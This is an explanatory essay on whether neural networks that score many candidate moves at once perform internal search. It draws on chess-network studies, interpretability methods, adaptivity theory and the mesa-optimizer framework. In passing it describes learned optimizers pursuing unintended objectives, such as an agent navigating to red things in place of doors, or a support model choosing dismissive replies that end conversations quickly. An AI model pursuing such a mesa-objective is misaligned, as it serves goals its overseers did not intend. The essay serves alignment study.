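# Does scoring many candidates at once count as search? One-shot evaluation and step-by-step expansion inside neural networks

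## What does it mean to say that a network searches internally?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody specifies how the network should produce those outputs. One method that training might produce is internal search, in which the network represents several possible answers and selects among them by some criterion before it outputs anything. Whether existing networks do this depends partly on how they work and partly on what counts as "search".

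The position comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6, which sacrifices the knight. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

A program could choose knight to g6 by recalling a pattern. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained some of their networks to predict the move that the chess engine Stockfish would choose in a given position. Such a network might play the knight move simply because knight sacrifices were associated with similar positions in its training data. It outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and the program plays the most likely one. But these probabilities are estimates of what Stockfish would play, and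 the method doesn't require the network to work out where any move leads.

A program could also score every legal move once. In the main version of the DeepMind system, the network receives a position together with one legal move and estimates White's chance of winning after it. The program repeats this for each legal move, about 30 in an average position, and plays the one with the highest estimate. No move's score depends on any other's, and the program never plays out the moves that would follow. To find the sacrifice, the network must have learned to rate it highly from the position and the move alone, despite the lost knight. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the chess site Lichess, and Ruoss and colleagues describe it as performing "no explicit search".

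A program could also explore what happens after promising moves. The full engine of Leela Chess Zero, the program that Jenner and colleagues studied, does this with Monte Carlo tree search. A network suggests moves and predicts the outcome of the positions they lead to, and the engine spends more of its effort on moves that look good so far. It may rate knight to g6 poorly at first, then raise that rating after examining the pawn capture and finding the rook move that follows. The extra computation improves its results. In the DeepMind tests, a Leela network choosing moves by itself solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles, while Leela with 400 simulated lines of play per move solved 99.6%.

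A candidate is an option that a process represents and could select, such as a chess move, a plan, a path or a word. The search space is the set of all candidates open to the process. It contains about 30 candidates for White's next move in chess, and about 27,000 for sequences of three moves (White, Black, White) if every position offers about 30 moves. Evaluation means giving a candidate a score, or a pass or fail, by some criterion, such as the chance of winning.

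In the DeepMind system and the Leela engine, ordinary code outside the network goes through the candidates and picks one. The claim that a network searches internally is stronger. It means that candidates, evaluation and selection all occur in the network's own computation, with no outside program organising them.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Much of the debate goes back to a definition from 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program that compares routes by length is an optimizer in this sense. So is the training process of a neural network, which searches through possible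 weight settings for ones that reduce a measure of error.

The definition concerns structure, not behaviour, so good results don't prove that a network is searching. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no procedure for doing so; the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues compare most image classifiers to the bottle cap, because training has optimized them to make few errors but they do not, in general, optimize anything themselves.

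Training might sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and its objective a mesa-objective. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry that training could produce a powerful optimizer unintentionally, and that its objective could differ from the one it was trained on. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might learn to reach red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would then skilfully navigate to the wrong place.

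In 2019, the best chess programs relied on hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network trained by trial and error to play well without it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search of its own. Strong networks of roughly that kind now exist. Leela's network still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess with the outer search switched off. The training differs from what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because Leela's network learned to imitate the results of tree search and the DeepMind networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Researchers can still use these networks to check the guess if they can tell what happens inside them. They must also agree on what counts as search, since the definition leaves room for dispute about how much a process must do to qualify.

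### What happens inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares of the chessboard as a token. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, 768 of them in Leela's case, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Leela's network has 15 layers, and the language model GPT-3 has 96.

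Each layer does two things. First comes attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head, one of several units that do this side by side, can bring what the network has stored at the square h4 over to the square g6. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe both parts as reading from and writing to a running state, the residual stream. Writing here means adding. If x(n) is the state at one position after layer n, then in the simplest form

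x(n) = x(n−1) + a(n) + m(n),

where a(n) is what attention contributes in that layer and m(n) is what the perceptron contributes. The residual stream at any depth is thus the original encoding of the token plus everything that the layers so far have added. (Leela's network also rescales the sum after each addition.) After the last layer, an output step turns the final state into scores, for each word in the vocabulary or, in Leela, for each possible move.

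A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and within it information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 7 can use what layers 1 to 6 have written at the same position or, through attention, at other positions. It cannot use layer 8's output or run again if its first result looks unpromising. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of them can build on another's result until the next layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another, and it is the same for a hard puzzle as for an easy one. The layers also have separate weights, so if a network needs the same routine for judging a move at two depths, training has to produce that routine twice.

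A language model can get around the limit by running more than one pass. Each pass produces one new token (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The surrounding program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass.

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and carries its internal state forward, so what it computes at one step can affect what those weights compute at the next. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a long computation.

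### How researchers look inside

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They are unlabeled, but researchers have a few tools for finding out what they represent.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For the puzzle above, one could train a probe on thousands of other positions to predict the square of White's follow-up move, using only the activations at the square of the first move. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. A flexible probe may also have memorised its training examples and found little in the network. For comparison, some studies train the same probe on a network with randomised weights, and those scores can be surprisingly good.

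Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. For example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the first sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the second to record the normal answer. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrites one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguished the two cases.

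Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can do a job alone. Corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so an experimenter who corrupts them one at a time will miss both.

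In chess, the second input is a slightly altered board. Jenner and colleagues made small random changes, such as removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's top move but barely affected a weaker network's. They did this to focus the experiment on what Leela does beyond shallow pattern recognition, which the weaker network presumably does too.

Ablation is less precise than patching, which lets the experimenter choose which difference to test. In ablation, the experimenter overwrites part of the activity with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what the network can no longer do. The part can be as small as a single number in one attention head. But an activation in the Colosseum example may encode that the text is English and that it concerns a location, as well as the identity of the landmark, and ablation removes all of this information together.

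The logit lens gives a provisional answer from a middle layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, by applying the output step that normally follows the last layer of the language model GPT-2 to earlier layers. Guesses from early layers were often nonsense, or merely the right sort of word, and later ones moved toward the final answer. After "model with 175", for instance, the middle layers favoured "million". Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what happens in the model, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it fails to give plausible readings on some models.

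*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the lens to Leela's network and applied it to another mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice. Before the first layer, the preferred moves were queen moves. The early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The sacrifice became the top choice only in the final output. The network could be trying one move after another, but it could equally be gradually revising a single answer, since a move that leads at layer 9 but not at layer 12 need not have been evaluated and rejected in between.

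Probes and patches leave the same uncertainty. If a probe can decode "rook to h4" from the middle of the network, that is good evidence that the network represents the follow-up move, and if a patch there spoils the right answer, that is good evidence that something at that spot matters. But both results are consistent with a network that compares many lines of play and with one that only ever represents a single line.

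Better tools would narrow this down, but no measurement would settle whether scoring a fixed set of candidates once is enough for search, or whether the later candidates must depend on how the earlier ones turned out. A network could score each of White's 30 or so moves independently in one layer and select the highest in the next. It would have candidates, a search space and an evaluation, and its objective may well be explicit. But it would never use the result of knight to g6 and the forced capture to decide that rook to h4 is worth examining.

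## How does scoring candidates once differ from expanding them step by step?

Scoring White's 30 or so moves side by side and following up the promising ones are both short programs, and they differ in only a few lines. One-shot evaluation starts from a set of candidates, C, that is complete before any scoring begins:

```
one_shot(C):
    for every c in C, in parallel:
        s[c] = score(c)
    return the c with the highest s[c]
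```

The loop can run in any order, or all at once, because no score depends on another. Only the last line compares candidates.

Expansion starts from a single candidate and builds new ones out of it. In chess, a candidate could be a sequence of moves, and its successors would be the same sequence with one more legal move added. Breadth-first search is the standard unguided version:

```
breadth_first(start):
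    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        c = remove the oldest item from queue
        if c passes the test: return c
        add every successor of c to queue
```

This procedure goes through all the one-move sequences, then all the two-move sequences, and so on. How good a sequence looks makes no difference to when its successors get their turn. Best-first search, a guided version, changes one line:

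```
best_first(start):
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        c = remove the item with the highest score from queue
        if c passes the test: return c
        add every successor of c to queue
```

Hill climbing is even simpler. It keeps only the best successor at each step, drops the rest for good, and stops when no successor improves on the current candidate.

In the knight puzzle, Black's reply is forced, so a sequence of three moves is a complete solution. Breadth-first search would find it after trying all the shorter sequences and at most 27,000 sequences of three moves. Best-first search could easily do worse. If its score only counted pieces, White would be a knight down after the pawn capture, and the program would try a great many other sequences before the rook move that follows. Hill climbing would probably never find the solution. Guidance helps only when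 early scores carry some information about later positions.

The procedures differ in what depends on what:

| Procedure | Do new candidates depend on earlier candidates? | Do new candidates depend on earlier scores? | Does stopping depend on scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot evaluation | no | no | no |
| Checking a fixed list in order until one passes | no | no | yes |
| Breadth-first search | yes | no | yes |
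| Best-first search, hill climbing | yes | yes | yes |

### What extra rounds buy

Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and a player has to find it by asking questions of the form "is it at least t?". The player asks one batch of questions per round and gets the answers only at the end of the round.

With k questions in a round, the player cuts the range into k + 1 intervals, and the answers reveal which interval contains the number. If the intervals are equally long, each round divides the number of remaining candidates by k + 1. After r rounds, 1,024/(k + 1)^r candidates remain, so the player needs

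(k + 1)^r ≥ 1,024.

Finding a number from 1 to 1,024 in one round takes 1,023 yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold from 2 to 1,024. Two rounds need only 31 questions each, 62 in total, because 32 × 32 = 1,024. The first round tests whether the number is at least 33, 65, 97 and so on up to 993. If the answers place it between 321 and 352, the second round tests the thresholds 322, 323 and so on up to 352. Five rounds need three questions each, 15 in total, and ten rounds need one question each, which is ordinary binary search.

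The player can't do better with unequal intervals, because the number could be in the longest one. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) gives the corresponding limit for looking up a key in a sorted table. A machine that reads at most p of the n entries per step needs at least log(n + 1)/log(p + 1) steps in the worst case. Thirty-one processors are therefore only five times as fast as one.

Two rounds take fewer questions because all 31 questions in the second batch concern the interval that the first batch identified, whereas a player with one round has to ask about every interval.

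But the saving also depends on which questions the rules allow. *Rounds in a combinatorial search problem* (2016) describes a basic version of the game in which the player may ask whether the number belongs to any set, and it treats the one-round game as the non-adaptive case. One round is enough in this version. The player can subtract 1 from the number, write the result as ten binary digits, and ask of each digit whether it is a 1. These ten questions find the number, and none of them depends on the answer to another. So whether a task requires several rounds depends on how candidates can be evaluated. Inside a neural network, training determines the evaluations, and a task that a programmer would solve in many steps may have a one-step solution.

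In the opposite case, one of 1,024 identical-looking boxes contains a prize. The player can only ask "is it in this box?", and a "no" rules out only that box. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker proved in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) that the best strategy with r rounds needs N(r + 1)/(2r) questions on average for N boxes, give or take one question. With two rounds, the player checks a random half of the boxes first, and checks the other 512 only if the prize isn't there. That happens half the time, so the average is 512 + 256 = 768 questions.

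| Rounds | Questions to find a number with "at least t?" | Average questions to find an unmarked prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 62 | 768 |
| 5 | 15 | 614 |
| 10 | 10 | 563 |

A player who opens the boxes one by one still needs about 512 questions on average, so asking in rounds can at most halve the average count. The saving comes entirely from stopping early, because the answers don't help the player choose the next box. If the prize is in the last box, the extra rounds save nothing. In both games the player selects one of 1,024 options, which is 10 bits of selection, but using early results to choose later questions helps in only one of them.

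*Searching for Search (old)*, a set of draft notes on how transformers might search, complicates the idea that guided expansion is the purest form of search. The notes look for tasks that a system could hardly do without comparing many options. Their most extreme example is reversing a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that similar inputs give unrelated outputs. The only way to find an input with a required output is to keep trying inputs, as Bitcoin miners do. The notes call this the "searchiest domain possible", but as in the prize-in-a-box game, a machine with enough processors could try all the inputs in one round and lose only the chance to stop early. The notes put a hill with a single peak at the other extreme, since a climber who always steps upward reaches the top without comparing routes. Mazes come in between because they have structure, but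 a wrong turn may look fine for a long time.

### Research on adaptivity

Computer scientists study the value of rounds as "adaptivity", mainly to learn how much parallel hardware can speed up a computation. Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, call an algorithm r-adaptive if it makes its queries in r rounds and no query depends on the answer to another in the same round. In each query, the algorithm submits a candidate and gets back its value. One-shot evaluation is thus 1-adaptive. The adaptive complexity of a problem is the smallest number of rounds that guarantees some fixed fraction of the best possible value, when each round may contain many queries but not exponentially many.

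The problem is to choose k of n items when their values overlap, such as 20 photographs to represent a large album. A second photograph of the same beach adds less than the first. The usual method, the greedy algorithm, tests each remaining photograph together with those already chosen, adds the best one, and repeats. This takes k rounds, and each round depends on the one before.

An algorithm cannot guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value in one round, even if it can query any collections. But k rounds are far more than necessary. Balkanski and Singer found an algorithm that guarantees close to a third of the best value in a number of rounds proportional to log n, so squaring the size of the album only doubles the number of rounds. They also proved that substantially fewer rounds are not enough.

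*An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) raised the guarantee to just under 1 − 1/e (about 63%), which is the greedy algorithm's guarantee and the best any efficient algorithm can offer. Its algorithm repeatedly discards items that add little to a random group of the remaining ones. Once a random group is good enough, the algorithm adds the whole group at once. The early scores still determine what comes later, but for many items at a time. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li and Liu, 2020) showed that getting very close to 63% requires the number of rounds to grow polynomially.

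Hill climbing needs far fewer queries with two rounds than with one. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (Brânzei and Li, 2021) gives the number of queries needed to find a local minimum on a grid, meaning a point lower than all its neighbours. For a square grid of n by n points, its formula gives on the order of n² queries for one round, n^(4/3) for two and n^(8/7) for three. If n is 1,000, that is roughly a million, 10,000 and 2,700 queries, ignoring constant factors.

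Two rounds of queries are enough to find a local minimum on this grid. The first round queries every point on a set of lines that divide the grid into 100-by-100 blocks. A downhill walk from the lowest of these points can never cross a line, because every point on the lines is at least as high as the starting point. So there is a local minimum at the starting point or in a block next to it, and the second round queries every point in those blocks.

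Other problems barely benefit from parallel work. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) studied bowl-shaped functions of n variables that may have sharp creases. They proved that an algorithm making many queries per round converges no faster than one making a single query, unless the number of rounds reaches about n^(1/3). Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994. In their hard cases, the variables are divided into blocks, and the algorithm can't get information about a block until it has learned the blocks before it.

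All these lower bounds assume that the algorithm has no information about the particular function except what its queries return. A chess network, by contrast, receives the whole position as input, and its weights contain what it learned from millions of other positions. The theorems therefore don't prove that it needs several rounds to find a good move, though they do show what kind of problem makes several rounds useful.

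Engineers rely on prior knowledge in a similar way when they look for good hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate. If they have many machines and little time, they may train a network with each of n combinations of settings in parallel and keep the best. Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search*, define this one-shot optimization as approximating the minimum of a function by its smallest value on a finite set of points. With only one round, the result depends on which points are in the set. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017) explains that a regular grid is a poor choice if only a few settings matter, because it repeats the same values of those settings. Cauwet and colleagues found that points spread more evenly than random ones improve the result only by a constant factor. They got much larger gains by changing where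 the points tend to fall, for instance by concentrating them toward the centre when they knew roughly where the best settings were likely to be.

A network that scores a fixed set of moves could be strong for the same reason. If training has already limited the set to sensible moves and made the network's scores accurate, a second round may add little.

One variant of the method falls between the categories. *One-Shot Decision-Making with and without Surrogates* (2019) distinguishes between picking the best evaluated point and using all the evaluations to choose a point that may not have been evaluated. For example, if settings 1, 2 and 4 give errors of 6, 3 and 3, a parabola through these values has its lowest point at 3, so an engineer might choose setting 3. This is a new candidate based on earlier scores, as in guided expansion, but the engineer never scores it.

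### Turning many rounds into one

Any procedure with several rounds has a one-round equivalent, which carries out every branch in advance and then keeps the one that turns out to apply.

Binary search on the numbers up to 1,024 begins with "is it at least 513?". The next question is "at least 769?" after a yes and "at least 257?" after a no. A player who can't wait for the first answer can ask all three questions together and ignore the irrelevant one. Asking the questions from all ten rounds together takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions, the same ones that a player limited to one round asks.

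If each round has b possible outcomes, r rounds have b^r branches, so ten rounds with 30 outcomes each have about 590 trillion. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2017) gives a general version of this count for algorithms that test whether a large object has some property by reading small parts of it. If such an algorithm makes q queries one after another, with |R| possible answers to each, a one-round algorithm can simulate it with |R|^q queries, or 2^q − 1 when the answers are yes or no.

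Removing even one round can greatly increase the number of queries needed. For a wide range of values of k, Canonne and Gur constructed properties that an algorithm can test with roughly k queries if it can adapt k times. If it can adapt only k − 1 times, it needs a number of queries proportional to n, the size parameter of the problem, which can be vastly larger than k.

But flattening is sometimes cheap. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, calculated the exact cost for a task in which an entry in one table gives the position to read in the next. With k tables of m entries each and d rounds, the minimum is

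(k − d)m + d

reads, for any d from 1 to k. An algorithm can follow d of the steps one entry at a time, and it has to read a whole table for each of the others. For three tables of 30 entries, that means 3 reads in three rounds, 32 in two and 61 in one.

A contrasting case is a tree in which every junction has 30 branches and a hidden signpost to one of them. Following the signposts for three steps also takes three reads in three rounds. To do it in a single round, though, the algorithm has to read the signposts at all 1 + 30 + 900 = 931 junctions it might reach. Gerbner and Keszegh (2011) proved in *Path-search in the pyramid and in other graphs* that no method does better on such trees. They studied the problem partly because Monte Carlo search programs have to play out games between two fixed strategies, where each move depends on the position produced by the last one.

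The tables need much less computation than the tree because all the paths go through the same three tables, while each path in the tree has its own junctions. Chess falls in between because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. A network that recognised what different lines of play have in common could flatten a search with far less computation than the full b^r.

A search in rounds and its flattened version give the same answer to every input, so we can tell which one a network uses from its answers alone only if the flattened version would be too large to fit in the network.

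### Scoring a whole game tree at once

Even without flattening, the number of rounds can depend on what one counts. Suppose a program scores, in parallel, all of the roughly 27,000 positions that can arise after three moves. It can't just pick the highest score, because Black has a say in what happens. It has to work backwards through the tree:

1. For each position after White's first move and Black's reply, take the maximum over White's 30 next moves.
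2. For each of White's first moves, take the minimum of those values over Black's 30 replies.
3. Choose the first move with the highest result.

Each step depends on the results of the one before, and each additional level of the tree would require another step. But the scores never affect which positions the program considers.

This program has one round under Balkanski and Singer's definition because it makes all its queries together. Balkanski and colleagues distinguish rounds from depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, whether or not the operations are queries. Depth includes the three steps above and the steps inside each evaluation, which could take up several layers in a network.

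People might disagree about whether this program searches. It scores each final position independently, as one-shot evaluation requires, but it calculates the value of knight to g6 from scores further down the tree. This could count as search if search means a chain of dependent evaluations, but not if early results must affect which candidates come next, even though the program would find the sacrifice and the mate. A transformer has much the same practical limit under either definition, because its fixed number of layers can combine only so many levels of a tree.

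### The traces each process should leave in a network

*Searching for Search (old)* suggests that, at minimum, a network that considers a future state should have a causal chain from the activations representing that state to the activations representing the chosen action. All the processes described above could meet this requirement, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at which layers candidates appear in and what happens to them when something earlier changes.

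If a network uses one-shot evaluation, probes should find all its candidates at about the same depth, followed by their scores. If the experimenter then uses activation patching to lower the score of knight to g6, the network may choose another move, but the other candidates and their scores should not change.

If the network expands candidates without guidance, longer sequences should appear in later layers than the shorter ones they extend. Erasing the representation of knight to g6 should also remove the representation of the rook move that follows it. Lowering the knight move's score should not remove the rook move, because the network would work out the continuation however bad the knight move looked.

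In guided expansion, a move's score should affect whether the network computes its continuations. The rook move should become readable only after the network has evaluated the knight move or the pawn capture, and its signal should weaken or disappear when the experimenter lowers that evaluation. Raising the evaluation of a different first move should bring up continuations of that move instead.

A flattened guided search would contain continuations of both good and bad first moves, and changing an early score would affect only which continuations the network uses in the end. This is hard to distinguish from unguided expansion, and the two may be equivalent.

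The order in which moves appear across layers is weak evidence of step-by-step expansion by itself. A follow-up move may become readable late because it takes more layers to compute, and a probe may miss it in the layers where it first appears. But in a single forward pass, later layers cannot affect earlier ones. If a continuation is already present in layer 6 and the network first evaluates the preceding move in layer 8, that evaluation cannot have produced the continuation.

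Changing a score is better evidence, provided that the experimenter changes nothing else, which is difficult because the activation that holds the score of knight to g6 may also hold the move itself. If a patch overwrites both and the rook move disappears, the result is consistent with both guided and unguided expansion. To avoid this, the experimenter can take the replacement activation from a position with the same legal moves in which the knight sacrifice fails, then use a probe to check that the network still represents the knight move after the patch. The experimenter can also change the score of an unrelated move by the same amount. If the rook move disappears then too, the patch has probably just disrupted the network.

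## Do definitions of search require more than one round?

Most definitions of search don't specify a number of rounds, even when they seem meant to describe a process with several steps. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer requires a system to search a space internally, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function" that the system explicitly represents. A network that scores each legal move once and picks the best seems to meet every condition, since none of them requires one score to affect what the network considers next.

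Hubinger and colleagues' examples of what a neural network optimizer might look like involve more than one step. One is TreeQN, an agent that estimates the value of its actions partly through a tree search over its own representations of future states. Another is Universal Planning Networks, which use gradient descent as part of their computation. Gradient descent improves a candidate by repeatedly changing it a little in the direction that most reduces some measure of error.

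The paper's example of image classifiers, which do not in general optimize anything, is harder to explain. A classifier scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score, which looks a lot like one-shot evaluation. Classifiers may fail the definition because one round of scoring isn't enough, or because they have no explicit objective. On the second explanation, the score for "cat" is the network's estimate of how likely the picture is to show a cat, and the network never tests that label against a separately represented standard. Hubinger and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and they acknowledge that "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimizer.

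In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said he thought depth was important because it lets a network "create many different possibilities and then refine those possibilities". But he also thought that a simple multilayer perceptron could implement "bare bones, search style things". When Filan asked whether a preference for shallow networks would work against search, Hubinger agreed, saying that mesa-optimization needs fairly long computations with several levels.

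Even this doesn't settle whether one round is enough. Scoring a set of moves and then comparing the scores already takes more than one level, and each score may take several layers to compute. In the same interview, Hubinger contrasted a lookup table, which quickly retrieves a stored answer, with an optimizer, which has to come up with options and select one. One-shot evaluation also comes up with options and selects one, but it doesn't refine them.

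### Selection and control

The 2019 definition prompted Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, which divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can construct or represent the elements of a search space, and it gets direct feedback on how good each one is. Only its final choice matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tries a candidate and measures its quality.

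A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. The missile uses its sensors to correct its course, but it can't go back and try another path. Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering selection but not control.

One round is enough for selection in this sense. The essay's most basic example is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others, although Demski says it has limited power because "it allows only one iteration". Demski also describes a one-round process that checks every option and outputs the best, which is possible if evaluation takes few enough resources. If evaluation takes infinite resources, the process can't test anything, so it has to output one option and try to make it a good one, which is pure control. A process counts as selection because it tries out options, and further iterations make it more powerful.

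Demski says that a clever search algorithm, which uses its results so far to decide what to evaluate next, behaves like a controller because each evaluation uses computing time that it can't get back. Guided expansion is therefore a selection process with a control process inside it. Anyone who reserves the word "search" for guided expansion is requiring the part that Demski classifies as control.

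That counts against the strict view but doesn't refute it, since Demski offers the distinction as a rough clustering, not a formal definition. Some systems are also hard to classify. Demski considers evolution an obvious selection process, but a commenter pointed out that evolution can only modify existing organisms, and that an organism's success depends on which others evolved before it. By the end of the essay, Demski suggests that the distinction may apply more to ways of analysing a system than to systems themselves. A chess program is a controller if we ask how well it plays a game, where every move counts, and a selector if we ask how it compares moves before playing one.

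*Searching for Search (old)* uses Demski's idea of selection to define search in transformers. Under the definition in these notes, a transformer searches if it contains a process that "instantiates candidate paths, evaluates them, and selects between them". The definition doesn't mention iteration either.

The notes also quote John Wentworth, who defines general search by what it achieves. A general search process takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Wentworth considers listing possible actions and evaluating the consequences of each wildly inefficient, but he still calls it "brute force search". On this definition, a network that scores legal moves once would fall short mainly because it can't take in a new objective, such as keeping the queens on the board for as long as possible.

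### Definitions that require iteration

Other researchers start from standard algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search and A*, a best-first method for finding short routes. These algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the set. If these algorithms are the model for search, one-shot evaluation lacks the last step.

A definition that covers all the usual search algorithms has to be much looser. Gradient descent starts with one option, binary search starts with the whole space, and another method starts with several random options, keeps the best and generates more like them. These have little in common except that each starts with a set of options, repeatedly uses the current set to produce a new one, and stops when it has made a choice. The options may be actions, outcomes to work backwards from, or intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a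 maze.

This definition does require iteration, but it is so broad that it gives a researcher almost no idea what to look for in a network. It also doesn't require scores to determine the next set, so a process that expands its candidates in a fixed order would qualify. It may not even exclude one-shot evaluation, because choosing one of 30 scored moves could count as producing a new set from another.

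### One procedure, two names

Jenner and colleagues studied how the chess network Leela looks ahead along a single line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which they describe as "what one might call *search*". This usage distinguishes search from look-ahead by the number of alternatives compared. A network that follows one line for seven moves looks ahead, but it doesn't search unless it compares that line with another. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela does consider several lines.

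Ruoss and colleagues call their chess programs "searchless", although the main one scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. Another version comes even closer to search. It works out the position that would result from each legal move, uses the network to estimate how good that position is for the opponent, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

*On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) treats this kind of choice as the smallest possible look-ahead search. A player who picks the best immediate response has a search tree that is "simply the star graph consisting of the root node and its children". With unlimited computing power, the tree would cover the whole remaining game.

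So a program that looks one move ahead is called searchless in one paper and a small search in the other, but the difference is only in terminology. Ruoss and colleagues use "search" as chess programmers usually do, to mean exploring many possible sequences of future moves while choosing a move.

| Source | What it requires | More than one round? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | A search space and an explicit objective, both internal | Not stated |
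| *Selection vs Control* | Trying out options and getting feedback on them | No, though one round has limited power |
| *Searching for Search (old)* | Candidate paths, evaluation and selection | Not stated |
| The broad iterative definition | New sets of options made from earlier sets | Yes |
| Jenner and colleagues | Comparing several lines of play | Not stated |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Exploring sequences of future moves | Yes, in their usage |
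| *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* | A tree of possible moves, however small | No |

### Why one round might be enough

Alignment researchers care about internal search mainly because of the objective. As Hubinger explained on AXRP, once a model selects from a large space of options by some criterion, that criterion has become a kind of objective, and we want it to be one we like. This can happen in a single round. Suppose a customer service model represents 1,000 possible replies, scores each by how quickly it would end the conversation, and sends the highest-scoring one. Customers will get dismissive replies whether or not the model used its first 500 scores to decide which replies to consider next.

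A coauthor of the 2019 paper gave a related reason in a comment on *Selection vs Control*. Given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller may stop working. The coauthor had fairly low confidence in this argument, but if it is right, it also applies to one-shot evaluation, as long as the scoring still works on the unfamiliar input.

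In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, by counting how many times an optimizer can halve the search space. This count is also the same whether the optimizer chooses in one round or ten.

Common usage also supports the inclusive view. Engineers use the terms "grid search" and "random search" for choosing a network's hyperparameters in a single round. Some researchers who test language models say a model is searching if it computes a value for each candidate and picks the highest.

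The number of rounds depends on whether some scores use the results of others, not on how many steps the hardware takes. One processor scores 30 moves in 30 steps, and 30 processors score them in one. If no score uses another, the process has one round on either machine.

The resource argument works better when the two processes actually differ. Suppose one program scores all of the roughly 27,000 sequences of three moves at once, and another uses early scores to choose 200 sequences to examine. If search requires guidance, only the second program searches, even though the first covers all the same sequences and many more. The second program uses guidance because it doesn't have the resources to check every sequence.

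Some optimizers don't iterate at all. A commenter on Demski's essay gave the example of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by algebra. For the function

f(x) = x² − 6x + 11,

the slope is 2x − 6, which is zero when x = 3, so the lowest point is at 3. The program never has to try 2 or 4. This shows that optimization doesn't require several rounds, but it gives little support to the view that one-shot evaluation is search. The program has no candidates to compare, so the natural conclusion is that some optimization isn't search of any kind.

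The main problem with the inclusive view is that it may count too much as search. At the end of each forward pass, a language model scores the tens of thousands of words and pieces of words in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program uses the scores to choose one. If that is search, every language model searches each time it produces a word, and we would learn nothing new from a claim to have discovered internal search in one of them.

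One possible reply is that the network's output is the whole set of probabilities, and the program outside it chooses the word. To search for its output, the network would have to compare different sets of probabilities, but it can produce one set without evaluating any others.

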